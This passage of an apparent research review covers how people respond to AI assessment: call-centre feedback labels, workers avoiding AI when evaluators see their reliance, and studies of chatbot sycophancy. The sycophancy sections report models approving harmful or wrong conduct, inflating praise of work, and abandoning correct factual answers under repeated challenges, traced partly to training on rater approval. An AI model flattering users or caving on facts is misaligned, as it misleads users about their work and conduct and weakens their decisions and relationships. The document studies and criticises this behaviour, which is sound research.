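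The effect was weaker but still present when people learned that an AI would handle the first stages and a person would make the final decision. Their answers fell between those for an AI alone and those for a human alone. In an exploratory analysis, people who expected an AI to assess them said they put less effort into tasks. That fits the lower quality of the captions for ChatGPT, though reporting less effort doesn't show that these people's work was worse.

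### AI feedback with and without its label

People also respond to feedback differently when they think it came from an AI. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, studied a large financial company in Asia whose employees phoned borrowers about overdue loans. For a month, 265 recent recruits received a daily email that highlighted mistakes in the previous day's calls and recommended better wording. An AI system wrote the emails for about half of them, and experienced managers wrote the rest. The company told a random half of each group that the AI was the author and the other half that a manager was, so about half of the recruits were misinformed.

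The table gives the average amount that a recruit collected per day, in local currency (10,000 was worth roughly $1,400):

| | Recruits believed the AI wrote it | Recruits believed a manager wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the feedback | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| A manager wrote the feedback | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Recruits who got feedback from the AI collected 12.9% more than those who got it from a manager, but recruits who believed an AI had written their feedback collected 5.4% less than those who believed a manager had. Switching from managers to AI would have raised collections by 13.3% if the company had concealed the AI, but by only 6.9%, about half as much, if it had disclosed it.

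The AI's emails were more thorough than the managers'. They listed about 24 mistakes each, compared with 11, and made more suggestions for each mistake. But recruits used less of the AI's advice when they knew where it came from. Among those who got its feedback, 18.4 mistakes from the first week had disappeared by the fourth if they thought a manager had written it, but only 14.1 if they knew an AI had.

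Tong and colleagues attribute this to the lower trust and greater fear of replacement among recruits who believed the feedback came from an AI. But the quality of the feedback affected trust much more than the label did. Recruits trusted the AI's feedback about 4.7 points more than the managers', whereas the AI label lowered trust by only 0.8 points on the same scale. Tong and colleagues treat the fear of replacement as a possible bias because the company was using AI to train its employees, not replace them. But they also cite a report that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering replacing staff with AI, so the fear had some basis.

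The label did the most harm among recruits who had been at the company for no more than about three months. Its effect was not statistically significant among longer-serving recruits, but these groups were small and nobody had worked there for more than seven months. Tong and colleagues suggest that companies could give AI feedback to experienced staff and managers' feedback to novices. This could backfire, because in their own data recruits who knew their feedback came from an AI still collected more than those who knew it came from a manager.

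In Logg and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people relied more on advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. But those participants were estimating things like a stranger's weight, while the recruits were reading criticism of their own work from a system that might one day replace them. No experiment has compared the two situations directly, and the call-centre system is much older than today's language models.

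### When an evaluator can see how often workers follow AI

Employers may also learn how much a worker uses AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) cites recent evidence that this can damage the worker's reputation. In one 2025 study, physicians thought that colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. Almog tested whether workers avoid AI to protect themselves from such judgments, even when following it would help them do the job.

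He hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, and analysed data from 449. They identified objects in 50 blurred photographs by the three-step procedure, with advice from VGG-19, the network that Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also used. The workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get a second job that paid $20. A score from a human-resources specialist would partly determine who got it.

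A random third of the workers knew the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All of them knew the specialist was instructed to favour whoever was likely to be most accurate at the same task, again with the AI's help.

| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% (could be chance) |
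| Switched to the AI's answer, share of all photographs | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched after disagreeing with the AI | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose reliance on the AI was hidden scored lower, on average, than they would have by always following it, and making reliance visible lowered scores further. Visibility didn't make workers any better at choosing when to switch. Almog checked this by reversing a random 14% of the switches made by workers with hidden reliance. This reduced their average gain from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by workers with visible reliance.

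Almog's model adds a penalty to the usual comparison of self-confidence with the AI's accuracy. A worker who expects an evaluator to mark her down for relying on AI should switch only when

her confidence in her own answer < AI's accuracy − penalty for switching

The penalty is how much the evaluator marks a worker down for each switch to the AI's answer, as a fraction of the credit for a correct answer. If the penalty is 0.2 and the AI is right 85% of the time, she should switch only when she is less than 65% sure of her own answer. She will then keep an answer she is 75% sure of, although switching would raise her chance of being right by 10 percentage points.

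Accuracy fell by 2.7 points while switching fell by 4.3 points, so workers lost about 0.6 of a correct answer for each switch they gave up. Workers with well-calibrated confidence would first give up the switches with the least to gain, and would accept so large a loss only if they expected an even larger penalty for switching. It seems more likely that many were too sure of the answers they kept.

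### What workers fear that AI use shows about them

Almog proposes that workers worry about seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment. After the task, each worker chose whether a public review on their Upwork profile should emphasise praise for their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. Among workers whose reliance on the AI was hidden, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of workers with visible reliance, who expected the review to say whether they had used the AI more or less than average. Effort was the most popular choice in both groups. The instructions reminded workers with visible reliance that heavy use of AI might concern future employers, which may have created some of the worry that Almog wanted to measure.

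Half of the workers whose reliance on the AI was visible also learned that the specialist knew about their good record on Upwork. Despite this reassurance, they avoided the AI just as much as the other half did. Some explained that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

The workers judged others in the way they feared being judged. When 93 of them returned for the second job, they rated 20 other workers based on those workers' accuracy and reliance in the first. They were more likely to be paired with someone they had rated highly, and they earned more if their partner did well. On average, one extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's rating by 1 point, while one extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches therefore lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one more mistake did.

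Some penalty could be reasonable, because fifty photographs give only a rough measure of accuracy, and someone who gets 80% right with few switches probably has better judgment of her own than someone who needs many to reach the same score. But a penalty that leads people to ignore good advice also lowers the accuracy that the evaluator wants. Almog thinks his results understate the problem in ordinary jobs, where evaluators have vaguer standards and workers have more reason to wonder how their AI use reflects on them.

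### Why AI and human evaluators might have opposite effects

The caption writers seemed to use AI more when an AI graded them, while the freelancers followed AI less when a person could see them do it. Both results make sense if people expect human evaluators, but not AI ones, to dislike AI use. In terms of Almog's model, an AI grader would remove the penalty that a human observer imposes. Almog and colleagues cite evidence of such a penalty from a study in which people assessing applications to a non-profit marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT, although nobody had asked them to.

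People may avoid AI to please a human evaluator, even when the evaluator would have preferred work done with AI. The graduate students gave higher grades to captions with pasted text, so some participants may have lost bonuses by writing everything themselves. The freelancers likewise gave up accuracy, the only quality the specialist had been told to reward.

A human observer doesn't always reduce reliance, however. As described earlier, clinicians in Nairobi resolved more red flags when managers tracked them, and judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. In those cases, observers could blame a person for overriding the machine, whereas the specialist in Almog's experiment could see how often workers had followed it. The effect of being watched may therefore depend on whether the observer can see, and is likely to criticise, reliance on the machine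 or departures from it.

Other explanations could account for the extra pasting under an AI grader:

- **Motivation:** people who care less about an AI's approval may be more willing to let a tool do the work.
- **Taste:** people may think that ChatGPT likes text in its own style, much as Goergen and colleagues' participants thought that an AI would like analytical people.
- **Honesty:** some may regard pasting as cheating and feel less bad about cheating a machine. Almog and colleagues cite earlier research in which the presence of humans deterred dishonesty.

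Neither experiment separates these explanations from fear of a human's disapproval. Almog's workers all had a human evaluator, and the caption writers did not know whether their grader would find out if they pasted text. The caption writers also had to find their own tool, while Almog's workers received the AI's advice as part of the job.

An experiment could vary whether a human or an AI evaluates the work and whether the evaluator can see how much the worker used AI. If people fear only a human's opinion, showing their AI use to an AI grader should make little difference. If they think any evaluator would mark them down for using AI, they should use less when either kind of evaluator can see it. If they believe an AI grader favours people who use AI, they might use more when that grader can see it.

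Employers may also come to expect workers to use AI and think worse of those who ignore its advice. Being watched would then increase reliance. Almog's model predicts that accuracy would still fall, because workers would switch to the AI's answer even when their own was more likely to be right.

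## What happens when the AI's assessment flatters the user?

Workers rarely choose to have an AI grade them, but many people ask a chatbot to judge their decisions or work. Someone who types "Was I right to stop speaking to my brother?" or "Is this business plan any good?" is asking for a normative assessment, even if the reply reads like friendly conversation. Many such assessments are too favourable, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

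### Agreement, praise and approval

A chatbot can flatter people about what they believe, what they make and what they do. It may agree that Nice is the capital of France, call a dull poem beautiful, or approve of a lie to an employer. A reply can also flatter a person in one of these ways while contradicting them in another. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's belief but approves of their conduct. Researchers can check a belief against the facts, but no fact settles whether someone treated another person fairly, so for conduct they usually compare the AI's verdict with other people's.

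*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces an AI's flattery to its training data, its design and the goals that developers set in training. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites evidence that raters may prefer a reply that agrees with them even when it is no more truthful. A chatbot trained to earn high ratings can therefore learn to praise work that doesn't deserve it.

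In terms of signal detection theory, such training lowers the chatbot's threshold for a favourable verdict. Suppose half of all business plans are good. An honest assessor praises 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones, while a flattering assessor praises 98% and 50%. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a plan is good:

| | Honest assessor | Flattering assessor |
|---|---|---|
| After praise | 82% | 66% |
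| After criticism | 11% | 4% |

Because the flattering assessor rarely criticizes, its praise is weaker evidence than an honest assessor's, and its criticism is stronger. A user who knows that it flatters can allow for this. If she thinks it is honest, its praise will leave her 82% sure of her plan when she should be 66% sure.

### How sycophantic are current models?

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, approved of what users had done or planned to do, counting only replies that took a clear position. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, humans approved 39% of the time and the models 48% more. The models also approved in 51% of cases on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and in 47% of cases where users described harmful acts such as deception or forgery.

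Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. A 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues put this at 50%. The figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was 0% and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. The human rate was 0% because the researchers chose posts in which the community had condemned the poster. Any second judge, human or machine, would probably side with some of those posters. The researchers report that their conclusion held when they compared the models with paid online raters instead.

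Naveed and Fain tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, with and without instructions about how agreeable to be:

| | Told to put accuracy first | No special instructions | Told to be supportive | Told to please the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave more positive feedback on work if the user liked it | 65% | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| Gave more positive feedback on work if the user wrote it | 64% | 80% | 81% | 81% |
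| Cleared both sides of the same conflict of blame | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Gave the right answer after repeated challenges | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |

The first two rows compare the model's feedback on the same work with and without the user's remark. They leave out ties, so 50% would mean the remark made no difference. For the third row, the model received each of 1,591 conflicts twice, once from each side. Sometimes neither side is at fault, but a model's verdict isn't useful to either side if it clears whoever describes the conflict.

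Without instructions, the model was already as generous about people's work as it was when told to please them, but it gave way on factual questions much less than it could have. A single sycophancy score would hide this difference. The instructions didn't change what the model knew, since all four versions answered 53% to 54% of ordinary exam questions correctly when no user pressed a view.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared 54 other models from eight companies by sending each 60 messages from people who were leaning towards a decision. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The imbalance has grown slightly since 2024, but this trend could easily be due to chance. The comparison dates from the first half of 2026 and GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, so these results may not hold for the largest models released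 since.

### Being told that you were right

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total to test how approval affects someone in a conflict. The preprint covered two of them, with 1,604 people. In the first two experiments, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the author's conduct. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past for eight rounds with a chatbot set up to approve or disapprove. The approving chatbot approved about as often as commercial models do.

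The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after approval than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7. All the differences are statistically significant.

| | Imagined conflict, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying source (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they felt | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
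| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approval made people feel 25% to 62% more in the right and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. It also seemed to affect their messages to the other person. 75% of those who met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who met with approval.

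The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, which made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second, some participants were told that a person had written the reply. They trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but it did not influence their view of the conflict any more. In Tong and colleagues' call-centre study, by contrast, recruits made less use of AI feedback when they knew an AI had produced it. That feedback listed their mistakes, however, and people may care less about who or what judged them when the judgement is welcome.

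People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly influenced by its approval. Participants often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it sided with them whatever they had done. Its replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and some of the effect may come from that omission.

None of the three experiments had a neutral group, so they can't show how far approval made people surer that they were right and how far disapproval made them less sure. They also can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that participants often took them as approval. In the real conflicts, the chatbot heard only one side, so it may have misled some participants by criticising them when they had behaved well.

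Willingness to ask an AI for advice again measures how attractive it is as an adviser, which is different from whether people follow a particular piece of its advice. Someone may return to a chatbot every evening because it comforts her and still ignore its advice about her mortgage. The standard measures of reliance require cases in which the AI disagrees with the person, so they can't be used when the AI always approves.

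### Does flattery push people further the way they lean?

Conlon and Schwardmann studied 1,510 people in the United States who each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 tasks such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings or working out a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted up to four minutes. The ordinary chatbot supported the person's leaning in 62% of its arguments, and the flattering one did so in 77%.

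The flattering chatbot barely changed the gap between the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions. The gap would have widened if flattery had pushed people further the way they were leaning. It was 1.03 standard deviations among people who decided alone, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth. That narrowing may be somewhat exaggerated, because a person who leans one way on a yes-or-no choice can only keep that answer or switch to the other. When the researchers used people's stated certainty for those choices, the estimate fell to 0.13.

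This surprised most experts, as 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap. A likely explanation is that more than a third of the ordinary chatbot's arguments still went against the person's leaning, and people may not have thought of those arguments themselves. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The flattering chatbot seemed to reduce errors less, though not every analysis confirmed this. It also made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary chatbot did. This pattern is consistent with flattery causing overconfidence.

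Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm when a decision touches on people's identity or pride. Most people have more pride at stake in a quarrel with a relative than in a tax calculation. Politics is also a sensitive subject. According to Naveed and Fain, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) found that political conversations with sycophantic AI left people with more extreme and more certain opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann add that standard models had no effect on opinions about the four issues in the study, and that only models made explicitly sycophantic or the opposite sometimes changed them. The study is therefore better evidence of what a flattering AI could do than of what ordinary chatbots were doing.

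Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and the moderation of social media with one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants changed their ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. On average, their confidence rose by a similar amount whichever version they used. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the version that put accuracy first, 9.7% with the version told to please and 3.6% with the version without special instructions, so more flattery did not consistently protect people's confidence.

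Agreement may be more harmful when it stops people from testing an idea. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment with 557 people based on Peter Wason's task, in which people try to discover a hidden rule. People doing this task tend to look only for examples that fit their first guess, and Conlon and Schwardmann cite the paper as evidence that AI can strengthen this habit.

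### Inflated feedback on people's writing

Few experiments have tested what happens when an AI overpraises someone's work. In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people each wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini and revised the emails themselves. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the drafts from 0 to 5 and was not shown which version had given the feedback.

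People who got feedback from the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the supportive version and about 9 for the other two. But the emails improved by a similar amount in every group, with gains ranging from 0.24 points for the version told to please to 0.34 for the accuracy-first version, and the final grades did not differ significantly.

Flattery may therefore lead people to revise less, though these emails were probably too easy for that to matter much. A novelist or a founder seeking investment would have more to lose if an AI praised a weak draft. The researchers also told all four versions of the AI to help participants improve their own writing and allowed every version to point out problems such as poor grammar, which may have made the feedback more alike.

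### Do people notice flattery?

Some users notice flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users were suspicious when replies opened with lavish praise for an ordinary question, or when the chatbot's position changed with the wording of the question. Some put the same question to other chatbots. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately proposed bad ideas and found that it supported them all.

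That last test is useful because it shows how often the chatbot praises bad work, which a user needs to know to interpret its praise. Users who caught the chatbot flattering them reported distrust and frustration. Others wanted the affirmation, especially people coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Noshin and colleagues found these discussions by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they can't show what share of all users notice the flattery.

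*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) had novices fix faults in machine-learning programs with the help of a chatbot. Those given a highly sycophantic chatbot relied on it too much and did poorly, but most users reported not noticing its sycophancy. Noticing flattery may not help much. Du and colleagues cite research in which praise from a computer improved people's opinion of it even when they knew the praise was insincere. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who named flattery as a major drawback of AI responded to the ordinary chatbot much as others did.

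People also don't seem to want as much flattery as possible. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, the two more flattering versions did no better than the version without special instructions. Participants rated that version above the one that put accuracy first, for trust (4.26 against 3.73 out of 5) and for satisfaction (4.41 against 3.76). Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference was only borderline significant.

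These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared approval with disapproval rather than with milder approval. People may dislike criticism but gain little from extra praise once a chatbot is friendly. If so, companies that train on user ratings have a reason to keep their chatbots agreeable, but no reason to keep making them more agreeable. Tone may also explain some of the difference in Naveed and Fain's study, because the version told to put accuracy first was also told to be brief and to skip unnecessary praise.

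### Does flattery raise or lower reliance?

In Lee and Moray's model, praise from an AI should lower a person's reliance on it if the praise raises her self-confidence more than her trust in the AI, and increase her reliance if it raises her trust more. The two effects lead to different choices only when the AI later disagrees with her. Suppose a chatbot approved when a woman stopped speaking to her brother, and a month later it advises her to accept his wedding invitation, which she had planned to refuse. She may refuse because she is now surer that she was in the right, or accept because she now trusts the chatbot more.

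The first prediction holds only if praise raises self-confidence, which Cheng and colleagues' results give some support for. But feeling right about one quarrel is different from being confident in one's judgement generally, and only general confidence should affect how a user treats advice on other matters. It is also unclear whether confidence gained from praise makes people reject advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's flattering chatbot moved people away from their leanings less than the ordinary one did, which fits the first prediction. However, it also gave them fewer arguments against those leanings, so even people who trusted it completely would have had less reason to move.

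On the second prediction, Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the AI more after it expressed approval. In Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment, described earlier, people whose AI had agreed with them on easy cases later switched to its answers more often on hard ones. That AI never praised anyone, though, and people might react differently to explicit flattery. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that extra flattery doesn't increase trust, and the Reddit discussions suggest that it destroys trust among people who recognise it.

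*Invisible Saboteurs* seems to support the second prediction, since the novices it studied relied too much on a sycophantic chatbot. But it also found that the chatbot reinforced their misconceptions, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a novice wrongly blames the data for a fault in her program, and the chatbot agrees. If she then spends an hour cleaning the data, she is both following the AI and sticking to her first answer, so either prediction could explain her behavior.

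Sycophantic AI also tends to give way when users object, as GPT-5.4-mini often did on factual questions. If the chatbot advises the woman to accept the wedding invitation but changes its advice when she objects, her refusal will match its final advice. A study that compared only her final decision with that advice would count this as reliance, although she rejected the original recommendation.

In a direct test, an AI would give some people accurate assessments of their work and others inflated ones. The same AI and an unfamiliar adviser would then disagree with them on new questions, without backing down. As with the clinic software's flags, if the inflated assessments changed how people responded to both advisers, that would suggest an effect on self-confidence, whereas a change only in responses to the AI would suggest an effect on trust in it.
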